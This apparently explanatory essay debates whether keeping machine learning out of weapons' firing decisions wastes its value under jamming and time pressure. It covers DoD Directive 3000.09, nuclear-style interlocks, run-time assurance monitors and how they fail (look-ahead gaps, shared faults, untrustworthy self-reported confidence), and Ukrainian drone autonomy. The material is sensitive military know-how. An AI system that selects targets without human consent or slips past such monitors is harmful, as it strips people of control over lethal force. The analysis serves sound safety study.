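# Whether keeping machine learning out of the firing decision defeats its purpose under jamming and time pressure

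## What it means to keep a learned component out of the firing decision

Armed forces use machine learning to help weapons find, recognise and follow targets. This software learns from data, such as thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, and sometimes fails in ways its makers did not foresee. Some weapon designers therefore let a learned component (trained software, typically a neural network) search for targets and steer the weapon, while a separate and much simpler mechanism controls whether it may fire. Critics think this arrangement gives up most of the military benefit of machine learning. They object most strongly in cases where enemy jamming cuts the radio link to the operator or an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond.

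Suppose a small attack drone is flying towards an armoured vehicle while a soldier some kilometres back watches through its camera. With 800 metres to go, a jammer near the vehicle drowns out the signal, and the soldier loses both the picture and control of the drone. What the drone does next depends on a choice its designer made months earlier. It can abandon the attack, continue towards the vehicle the soldier had already marked, or attack whatever its software recognises as an enemy vehicle, marked or not.

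The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's rules on autonomy in weapons, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the link was lost or degraded, they would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. This allowed the designer the first two options and ruled out the third. The 2023 revision, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits this requirement. It treats a drone built for the third option as an autonomous weapon, which it does not ban, but three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception or a waiver applies. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and experts keep citing an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The wording may change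 again. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### From search to detonation

An attack has six steps: search, recognition, selection, consent, guidance and detonation, though their order can vary. A learned component can be used at any step, but the consequences of its mistakes depend on the step.

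During the search, sensors sweep an area and the software flags parts of the image that deserve a closer look. If the software makes a mistake, either a tank goes unnoticed and survives, or someone wastes a moment checking a haystack.

Recognition labels the object as a tank, lorry, tractor or ambulance, for example. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that onboard recognition has an average range of about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and reaches 2 km in the best conditions. The software needs a steady supply of fresh battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A false label causes harm only through what later steps do with it.

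Selection is the choice of which object the weapon will attack. A person can make this choice, for example by drawing a box around a vehicle on a screen. In machine selection, the weapon makes it without a person having marked anything. If a learned component makes the choice, it selects the wrong target when it mislabels an object. Under the 2023 directive, an operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class or a particular model of tank does not count as a group. An order to hit any tank of a certain type in a certain valley therefore leaves selection to the machine.

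Consent is the permission to attack the selected target. Where a design has no separate consent step, the learned component's confidence score serves as consent, and the weapon attacks when the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. An error here is worse than one at an earlier step because no later step checks whether the target was the right one. Consent can also become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers single tanks that the drones then find nearby, and who is responsible if they are the wrong ones.

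Guidance steers the weapon to the target. Over the last stretch of flight, this is usually terminal guidance, onboard steering that needs no operator input. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But a tracker can switch to the wrong object. If the marked vehicle passes behind a barn and a bus comes out on the other side, the software may follow the bus. The result is a wrong engagement, an attack on something the weapon should not have attacked, even though recognition, selection and consent were all correct.

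A simple contact switch usually triggers detonation. A learned component could time the burst instead, and its errors would be duds and explosions in the wrong place.

### Confinement and its two kinds of interlock

Confinement is a design in which no output of the learned component can cause firing by itself. Something else must also agree with the facts, and that something is a deterministic interlock: a fixed device or rule that blocks firing unless stated conditions hold, and gives the same answer to the same inputs every time. Let R stand for "the learned component's output is *attack*", and C₁ to Cₙ for the conditions that the interlocks check. An unconfined weapon follows the rule

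fire = R

and a confined one

fire = R and C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ.

Whatever goes wrong inside R, the weapon can fire only in circumstances where every C holds. The engineers can then put their effort into the C's, which are few and short. (A neural network with frozen weights often gives repeatable answers too. Repeatability alone is not the point; people can check a timer against every input that matters, and they cannot do that with a network that takes in camera images.)

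Confinement limits the damage from a learned component's errors, but how much depends on the conditions, and some errors still satisfy them. A boundary around a stretch of front line keeps a drone that makes an error out of the town behind it, but doesn't prevent the drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank inside the boundary. The drone that followed the bus would also pass an interlock that checks only for the soldier's consent, because the soldier had consented, though to a different vehicle.

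Interlocks are either onboard or link-dependent. An onboard interlock is a limit, such as a boundary, a timer or a maximum speed, that the weapon checks itself without a radio link. A link-dependent interlock opens only when a signal, usually an operator's consent, arrives over a communications link. One requirement in the 2023 directive allows for both kinds. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended or, if it cannot, either terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input. Human Rights Watch (2023), which is otherwise critical of the directive, welcomed the addition of geographic and other operational limits to the time limit in the 2012 version. The directive does not prescribe a mechanism for checking time and area, or require the check to be deterministic or separate from the learned software.

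Under jamming, termination is the only one of the directive's two remedies left. More generally, jamming the operator's link disables the interlocks that depend on it but leaves onboard ones working. If the consent interlock is fail-closed, meaning that it blocks firing when its input is missing, anyone with a strong enough jammer can switch the weapon off. Each time this blocks an attack on a genuine target that should have gone ahead, the result is a false veto. If the interlock instead allows firing when the signal is missing, the weapon fires without consent when nobody can see what it is doing. Any link-dependent interlock has one of these two problems. An onboard timer has neither, but it provides much less information than a person looking at a picture.

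The two kinds also differ in how long they take. A drone at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels 140 metres while an operator takes five seconds to look and press a button. That is often tolerable. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and comes into view 5 km away arrives in about seven seconds, and a five-second reply uses most of that time. A processor compares a position with a stored boundary in well under a thousandth of a second.

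Many weapons get their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. A boundary check is truly onboard only if the weapon can find its position without those signals, for example from its own motion sensors. If it uses a neural network to match camera images to a map, the interlock's input comes from a learned component, and part of the separation that confinement was supposed to provide is lost.

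### The precedent in nuclear weapon safety

The best-developed version of this approach comes from nuclear weapons and long predates the idea of putting neural networks into munitions. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how American designers developed it. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch in the "safe" position, kept the firing signal from the explosives. Engineers already knew that short circuits or human error had moved switches of that kind out of the safe position in other cases.

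In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set numerical limits on accidental detonation that are still in place. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 5, 2026) gives them as one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments and one in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. People who quote these figures tend to omit two qualifications. The limits apply only before the weapon receives its "enabling input stimuli", the special signals that operate its safety devices. They are also design requirements that the nuclear agency takes into negotiations with the military over new or refurbished weapons, not measured accident rates for the existing stockpile. According to the order, the word "prevent" "implies an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed".

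No test programme could confirm such odds. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million staged accidents without a failure, and supporting one in a billion would take about three billion weapon lifetimes without one. Around 1968, Sandia's safety engineers saw that there had been far too few real accidents for statistics and that the range of possible accidents was too large to cover.

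So they turned to barriers whose behaviour they could analyse. A sealed metal enclosure isolates the firing parts from stray energy. The way in is through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that opens the path only for one complex signal pattern, which a fire or short circuit is unlikely to imitate. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in the safe state. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate. It contains a material that melts well before the barriers fail, so a fire disables the bomb before it can breach the enclosure. If barriers each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, two will fail together once in a million times and three once in a billion. Weaver adds that independence gets harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. If the second barrier fails in half the cases where the first does, the pair fails once in 2,000 times instead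 of once in a million.

The same reasoning applies well to learned components. Nobody can list all the scenes a drone's camera might record, and each retraining produces a somewhat different component, so earlier trials are weaker evidence of how it will behave. An interlock stays the same when the software behind it changes. Aviation engineers use a similar approach called run-time assurance, in which simple, verified software can overrule complex software.

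The nuclear odds do not apply to attack drones. They concern a weapon that nobody has yet enabled and do not measure what a properly enabled weapon hits, while most of the worry with an attack drone begins after arming. A cheap drone's interlocks may well share one battery, one processor and one position estimate, in which case they would not be independent either.

Nuclear engineers met the critics' objection early on. They call it the "always/never" problem: a weapon must always work when its owner wants it to and never otherwise, but any part added to prevent unwanted use can fail and keep the weapon from working when it is needed. When Sandia pushed in the late 1950s for extra sensing switches on missile warheads, the Army resisted because another switch would reduce reliability.

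### Automatic, learned, and without consent

People arguing about these weapons often confuse three properties. A weapon is automatic if it acts on its own once some condition occurs. It contains a learned component if part of its behaviour comes from training. It acts without human consent if no person has approved the attack on that particular target or group.

A pressure mine detonates without human approval and has no learned component. (The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines.) The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks radar transmitters, needs no approval for each radar it attacks. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, yet homing on a radar beam requires no training on data. Anduril's Altius drones are close to the reverse. Their software recognises and tracks targets, and they could plausibly run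 the whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and its definition does not mention learning. Confinement depends on whether a learned component can cause the weapon to fire. A weapon with a timer, a boundary and no operator can be confined, while a remotely piloted drone is unconfined if a glitch in its recognition software can set off the charge. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous in the field "by doctrine and policy alone", which restrain the crew but do not block a firing signal.

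### Three views

One view is that keeping machine learning out of the firing decision defeats its purpose in weapons, because that decision is where a learned component is most valuable once the operator is cut off or too slow. A second view is that the restriction keeps most of the value, because machine learning is mainly useful for finding, recognising and tracking targets, and onboard interlocks still work under jamming and at machine speed. A third view is that the restriction works but will not last, because competing armed forces will remove the interlocks.

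## The case that confinement discards the military value of machine learning

Critics of confinement start from the conditions of a large war and conclude that a weapon which waits for permission will lose. In its strongest form, their argument runs:

1. The enemy will cut the links between many weapons and their operators.
2. Some engagements are over before a person can look, decide and answer.
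3. Trained operators are scarce, while drones are cheap and plentiful.
4. At least one opponent will accept machine selection.
5. A force whose weapons must wait for permission will therefore lose to a force whose weapons need none.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, made most of this case at a TED conference. Answering questions after his talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (Luckey, 2025), he rejected the idea of making every weapon remote-controlled. He argued that wars on the scale he expects "don't lend themselves to a one-to-one ratio of people to systems", and that if an enemy can "break the remote part", then "everything falls apart". He had already warned that authoritarian regimes would take the lead if the United States did not, and that they would not be concerned about American ethical norms.

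### Links, seconds and opponents

Ukrainian planners share Luckey's premise about links. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, said his organisation was already preparing for a front line on which pilots have no connection to their drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. (Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable keep their link under jamming, so the premise is about radio.)

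Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, put the argument about time bluntly at a defence forum in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He would let people supervise the software, but thought that a side that tried to intervene would also lose, because a person is much slower than a machine. On that view, a supervisor's veto is as unusable as a requirement for human consent, since exercising it would lose the fight. By July 2026, when he was out of office, Kendall was attaching two conditions. "Let the AI do it", he said in remarks reported in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), but only once it decides better than a person whom to kill and testing has given the air force confidence in it.

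Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argues from two examples reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. In the other, a laser shoots down drones on its own while the soldiers on a base sleep. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Michael put the number of drones in the hundreds and added that software might have to tell a decoy from a warhead and choose a weapon to match. The decoy example helps his side most, because telling decoys from warheads is a recognition problem that a simple fixed rule may not solve.

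Ninety seconds, however, is plenty of time for one person to approve one shot. If each decision takes five seconds, an operator runs out of time to approve every shot individually only when there are many attackers. Thirty missiles in 90 seconds leave three seconds per decision, and 300 drones in a minute leave a fifth of a second. Even then, an operator who is awake could approve the defence against the whole barrage with one press of a button.

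Some commanders accept the premise about time but not the conclusion. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, advised relying more on machines for more defensive tasks. For attacks, his rule was "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations", according to the transcript of the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025).

Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, expects that some states and armed groups will not hesitate to let software fire weapons. He points out that the human trigger in a modern weapon is only a switch, usually digital, and that a designer can easily enable software to close it. Ukraine may already face such an opponent. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July, and that analysis of the wreckage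 showed it had chosen its own target. The American evidence is less direct, because when Michael said on the Reagan panel that the adversary has "no rules", he was talking about AI agents that break into computer networks.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted in remarks quoted by Euromaidan Press that by 2027 people will be "fully or partially removed" from controlling weapons and from "decision-making about target engagement". The outlet treats 2027 as a deadline by which Ukraine must master autonomous weapons or face an enemy who has. The forecast is weaker than the deadline suggests, since "partially" would cover a war in which a person still makes the firing decision for most weapons.

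### One pilot, one drone

Scarce operators and jammed links are separate problems, though speakers often treat them as one. If engineers built a radio link no jammer could break, the jamming argument would no longer apply, but a force with 1,000 pilots, each flying one drone, could still fly only 1,000 drones at a time.

This limit is a serious problem for Ukraine. Russia's manpower advantage is usually estimated at about 3 to 1, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Russia also targets drone pilots. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025) reports that Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack them, and that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, responded with plans for more remote operation and eventually autonomy. Recruiting more pilots would not fully solve the problem, because pilots working close together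 interfere with one another's radio signals. A Ukrainian developer who described this interference to dev.ua also said that there are too few air defence operators for the number of Russian aircraft and long-range Shahed drones. The developer called autonomous loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack, "the only way out".

Yaroslav Azhnyuk has made the largest claim. He founded and runs The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules for FPV drones, which are small attack drones that a pilot steers through a camera. He told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". He also said that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was not in sight.

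A rough calculation shows why he wants more than operator lock, his company's main product. With operator lock, a person marks a target while the link still works, and the weapon then follows only that target. Suppose a 20-minute flight needs a pilot's full attention until the pilot locks the drone onto its target from 800 metres away. At 100 km/h the drone covers the remaining distance in 29 seconds, so the lock frees the pilot for about 2 percent of the flight. The lock may make each drone much more likely to hit, but it hardly increases the number of drones a pilot can fly. To handle 100 times as many, the pilot could spend only 12 seconds on each.

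Takeoff, navigation and search would have to happen without a person, but 12 seconds is long enough for someone to look at a picture and approve an attack. A shortage of pilots is therefore a strong reason to automate flying and searching, but a weaker reason to automate approval. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, foresees this split in air defence. He said in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) that one day about ten people will approve interceptions and the interceptors will fly to their targets automatically.

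Critics can answer Aloian by calculating how much time each approval would allow. Euromaidan Press compares 700 autonomous interceptors with the 700 pilots who would otherwise fly them. If ten people had to approve 700 interceptions spread over ten minutes, each would have between eight and nine seconds per decision. If the attack came within one minute, each would have less than one second, and they would either approve by reflex or delay the interceptions. They would also need a working link to every interceptor. The manpower argument therefore supports using machine learning in the firing decision only when combined with the premises about time or jamming.

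Luckey's plans for the US Navy show the same gap. In the Hoover Institution's *Palmer Luckey Wants America to Win* (2026), he called for a fleet of about a thousand ships or more and said the country could never find enough people to crew it the way ships are crewed today. But he expects the most common ships to have small crews, such as a destroyer with 50 people aboard. A crew that size couldn't do every job on a destroyer, but it would be more than large enough to keep control of the weapons.

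### A target seen too late

The most direct objection to confinement is that recognition is of little use if the weapon may not act on it. A drone might lose its link three kilometres before the area it was sent to search, and some minutes later its software might find a howitzer under a net. Nobody marked the howitzer earlier because nobody had seen it, and nobody can mark it now. If the consent interlock is fail-closed, the drone cannot attack. Without a link it cannot report the howitzer's position either, so it circles until its battery is empty.

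Operator lock works only if the operator can make out the target before the link fails. The developer who spoke to dev.ua said an FPV drone's camera shows a target at 50–100 metres, and CSIS puts the average range for onboard recognition in combat at about 1 km. A jammer that breaks the link at 3 km prevents the lock in either case.

The critics' point can be written as a product. Let *N* be the number of real targets that a group of drones passes after losing its links, *r* the share the software recognises, *a* the share it may attack without further permission, and *h* the share of attacks that hit. Then

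targets hit = N × r × a × h.

A weapon that needs fresh consent for each target has *a* = 0 once the link is gone. Better recognition raises *r* and better guidance raises *h*, but the result stays at zero. On this view, an army that pays for recognition but withholds authority to act gains nothing in the situation where it most needs help. Fedorov, now defence minister, wants the functions joined. He said that in the next step "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026), and he expects drones that select their own targets to change the course of war.

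The product is correct, but *N* counts only targets that nobody had identified before the link failed. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 km away against fixed, valuable targets such as radars, jamming stations and air defences. A commander can often choose a radar as a target before takeoff. The critics' case is therefore weaker for fixed targets than for mobile targets that appear without warning, where it is strongest.

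The formula also leaves out wrong engagements, which rise with *a* too. In early 2025 Ukrainian forces did not let drones make the whole decision because the software still made too many mistakes and false identifications, according to an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Later that year Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras could tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian. Anthropic, the AI company whose limits on military use Michael was fighting, objected in 2026 that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The numbered argument therefore depends on the machine choosing well enough, a premise it leaves unstated and Kendall is unusual in stating.

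Luckey thinks that engineers can meet this condition. In the Hoover Institution interview he said that they can build combat software, even with AI, that responds identically every time and whose behaviour they can formally verify. He added that the heat, outline, radio emissions and wake of a Chinese destroyer make it impossible to confuse with a fishing boat. If he is right, a separate interlock adds little except false vetoes. His example is easy, though, because a destroyer is huge, noisy and alone on flat water. A soldier in a treeline fills only a few dozen pixels in a cheap camera's image. Identical responses also don't guarantee correct ones, since a network can give the same wrong answer every time.

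### Who makes the case

Many of these speakers sell what they recommend. Anduril expected revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026 and was valued at around $60 billion, according to figures put to Luckey in the same interview. The Fourth Law raised money in 2025 from venture capital funds and private investors in Europe and North America, according to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The company's published plans progress from terminal guidance to full autonomy and swarms. Its communications director is Maksym Savanevskyi, whose October interview with LB.ua was headlined "It is already impossible to stop the development". Yuriy Humenchuk, who runs the weapons firm Trident Group, said in 24 Канал's *Это вопрос времени* (2026) that full independence for medium-range strike drones is a matter of time.

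The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business. You have to sell something," she told the Kyiv Independent. According to a rival manufacturer quoted by Euromaidan Press, a company sold soldiers cheap guidance kits without training in spring 2024, the kits performed badly, and interest in AI guidance had collapsed by June.

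A seller's claims about jamming may still be correct, and the number of pilots can be checked. The forecasts deserve more suspicion. Azhnyuk offered no trial to support his factor of 100. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects pressure for speed to push people out of the loop eventually, but thinks it will take decades. Not all commanders welcome that prospect. 24 Канал's *Людство втрачає контроль* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone forces, warned in September that humanity is losing control of military AI.

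### What must be true for the argument to work

Even if all four premises hold, they count against confinement only if two further conditions are met. The first is that most of a learned component's value comes from selecting targets rather than guiding the weapon to them. The Fourth Law's best-known module, TFL-1, guides a drone after a person has selected the target, and the company advertises a fourfold gain in hits from this guidance alone. If guidance accounts for most of the benefit, a confined weapon can keep it.

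The other condition is that interlocks are slow or need a link. Kendall, Luckey and Michael all object to waiting for a human, and none of their examples depends on an onboard interlock. Kendall even describes a fixed limit that did no harm. Military Times reports that he flew in an AI-controlled F-16 that had to stay above 10,000 feet in a mock dogfight. Each time it reached that floor, it pulled up and went straight back into the manoeuvre, and he judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because the floor restricted flying, not firing. To object to an onboard interlock, critics would have to argue instead that it causes too many false vetoes.

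## The case that confinement keeps most of that value

Most of what machine learning does for a weapon happens before the decision to fire. Trained software picks a vehicle out of a cluttered image, follows it past trees and steers towards it when satellite signals fail. The gains that CSIS and The Fourth Law report for Ukrainian drones came from navigation and terminal guidance. Defenders of confinement infer that a check placed after these steps keeps most of the benefit. An onboard interlock is almost instant and needs no radio link, so jamming and short deadlines barely affect it.

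Defenders also dispute a value in the critics' formula, targets hit = *N* × *r* × *a* × *h*. Critics set *a*, the share of recognised targets that the weapon may attack without further permission, to zero once the link is gone. That zero results from requiring fresh consent by radio, not from confinement. A drone whose only interlocks are a boundary and a timer can still attack the howitzer under the net if the howitzer is inside the boundary and time remains. If nine in ten recognised targets meet these conditions, *a* is 0.9 and the force loses a tenth of its hits. However, nobody has approved the attack on that howitzer. Confinement by onboard interlocks alone lets the machine select targets, so it does not satisfy people who want a human decision on each one.

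A boundary still greatly limits where a drone can attack. A drone that can fly 20 km in any direction can reach about 1,250 square kilometres of ground. If its interlock permits attacks only within a strip of 10 square kilometres, more than 99 percent of that ground is off limits, however badly the software misidentifies objects there.

Some engineers want more separation than confinement requires. *ARYA* (2026), in which developers describe their own software architecture, includes a weapon guidance system that steers only by fixed physics equations. Three learned models predict manoeuvres, anomalies and the effects of weather, but only as advice. The developers report 98.5 percent accuracy for the manoeuvre predictor but still keep it out of the control loop, because a prediction error could kill. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies autonomous systems, would go further for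 generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. She has called for barring it from controlling or guiding any weapon until engineers can model and predict its fabrications, according to *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025).

Physics equations suit an interceptor that flies towards a point it can calculate. But a camera-guided drone chasing a lorry needs a tracker, and the good trackers use machine learning. For that drone, the stricter rule would lose much of the value the defenders say they can keep.

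### How run-time assurance works

The engineering behind the defenders' case is run-time assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control software too complex to verify. *GURU* (2026) lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. Many times a second, the machine goes through the same cycle:

1. The untrusted component, which may be a neural network, proposes an action such as a turn.
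2. A monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, calculates whether the action would keep the machine within its limits and leave it room to recover.
3. If so, a switch passes the action to the motors.
4. If not, the switch hands control to a fallback, a plain controller that engineers have verified in advance.

A monitor can easily leave the fallback too little room to recover. A drone that flies at 28 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 28² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 78 metres, to stop. If its monitor checks only one second ahead, it will detect the boundary from 28 metres away, and the drone will overshoot by 50 metres even if the fallback works perfectly. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that popular look-ahead rules have this flaw, because inertia and delay can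 make recovery impossible before the fallback takes over. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed, which here means at least 78 metres before the boundary.

The method has flown on a fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a monitor on a modified F-16 and set limits on altitude, position and g-force. Instead of switching abruptly, their system blends the pilot's commands with those of a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gives the fallback more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The system passed all 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. (In the g-force test the aircraft did exceed its limit by a fraction of a g, because it lags slightly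 behind its commands.)

A human pilot acted as the untrusted component in those flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers a neural network at the controls, but in simulation. That aircraft also stayed within its limits once the researchers had tuned the monitor.

### What the guarantee covers

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove what such a system can promise. If the check is a fixed calculation, then

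probability of breaking a stated limit ≤ Γ + η.

Here Γ (gamma) is the probability that the machine's true state, such as its position, falls outside the monitor's estimated range at some point in the mission. η (eta) is the risk that remains after the design work, such as the fallback failing in conditions its engineers thought it could handle. If Γ is 1 percent and η is 0.1 percent, the drone has at most a 1.1 percent chance of breaking the limit on a mission.

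The formula for the bound does not include the learned component, so the bound stays the same even if an army retrains that component every week or an enemy corrupts it. A worse network makes the monitor intervene more often, which reduces performance. For a weapon whose recognition software needs constant updates, the bound's independence from the network is the strongest technical argument for confinement.

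This guarantee holds only if every command to the motors, or in a weapon to the firing circuit, passes through the check. The fallback must also work from any state in which the monitor hands over control, and the estimate of Γ must stay reliable when the enemy interferes, for example by faking satellite signals.

A second neural network is a poor substitute for a fixed check. Suppose it wrongly passes 5 percent of bad candidates, and a circling drone keeps submitting candidates until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40 percent after ten bad candidates and 92 percent after fifty. Wan and colleagues also rule out waiving the check when the learned component reports high confidence, since a faulty component can report high confidence every time. *GURU* adds that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse on unfamiliar data, which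 is where an independent check matters most.

### When the monitor blocks too much

A monitor simple enough for engineers to verify usually works from coarse measurements, so it needs wide margins and stops the machine in many situations that aren't dangerous. Miller and colleagues describe existing designs as "well-known to be overly conservative".

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers fitted the US Air Force's F-16 with six different warning systems to keep pilots from flying into the ground. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The successor, Auto GCAS, takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up by itself. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its duties, after doing no harm and not interfering.

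The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The system contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, and it supervises human pilots. Still, it shows that a fixed check can act fast enough to save a diving jet and interfere so rarely that pilots leave it on. However, the hazard it checks for is mapped terrain, which doesn't move or disguise itself as a target can.

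In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, try to make monitors less clumsy by letting them use some of the learned component's output. They designed it for self-driving vehicles and tested it only in simulation, with stationary obstacles.

In the older design, a neural network drives while a monitor detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Geometry guarantees that the monitor detects any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. This bound sets a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor has no lane information, so it brakes hard for a car parked in the next lane. In the new design, the network passes its lane boundaries to the monitor, which still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only eases off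 for one in the next lane and ignores anything beyond that.

The simulated network missed every obstacle, because the researchers had replayed its driving from an empty road:

| Ten runs of each design | Network alone | Older monitor | Monitor with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in own lane: collisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
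| Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Lane data raised the completion rate from 0.1 to 0.7 without a collision, although the completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's position back to the planning software, which could then choose a new path before the brakes came on. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

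Bansal and colleagues also derive which learned outputs a monitor may use. It may use lane detection, which neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, so a fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach the monitor through the lane data. It may not use software that prepares images for the obstacle detector, because one fault there could make both the detector and its monitor miss an obstacle. They also exclude anything that uses the obstacle detector's results, because that would create a loop their proof does not cover.

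The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection fails by itself. If lane detection fails as well, the new design is riskier than the old one. If each fault has a 50 percent chance of spreading along each link, the paper's formulas give a 75 percent chance of a dangerous command with no monitor, 50 percent with the older monitor and 62.5 percent with the new one. A joint failure is plausible because both outputs came from a single network fed by the same sensors.

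For a drone, the closest equivalent of lane detection might be software that finds the drone's position by matching camera images to a map. It need not share anything with the software that recognises targets, so it seems to qualify. Bansal and colleagues accept learned lane data partly because a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe with or without a monitor. But that reason doesn't apply to a drone's boundary, which exists to contain a drone that has gone wrong. If the map-matching fails, the boundary fails too, so a designer who uses map-matching has to count its error rate in Γ.

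### A legal interlock on a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) applies the idea to military orders. It describes a "legal interlock" that checks each act of an AI system against signed instructions before the act takes place. For a military system, those instructions include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan, partly rewritten as clauses that a machine can evaluate. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a named person or forward it to a central server. Learned software may add restrictions but can never turn a denial into permission.

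A dedicated chip inside the machine holds the clauses that must work without a radio link. These clauses set the area, period and classes of target for the mission, and the machine's authority lapses outside them. A commander's order to cancel the mission cannot reach the machine during a radio blackout, so only these limits apply until the link returns. For designated kinds of attack, the plan can also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

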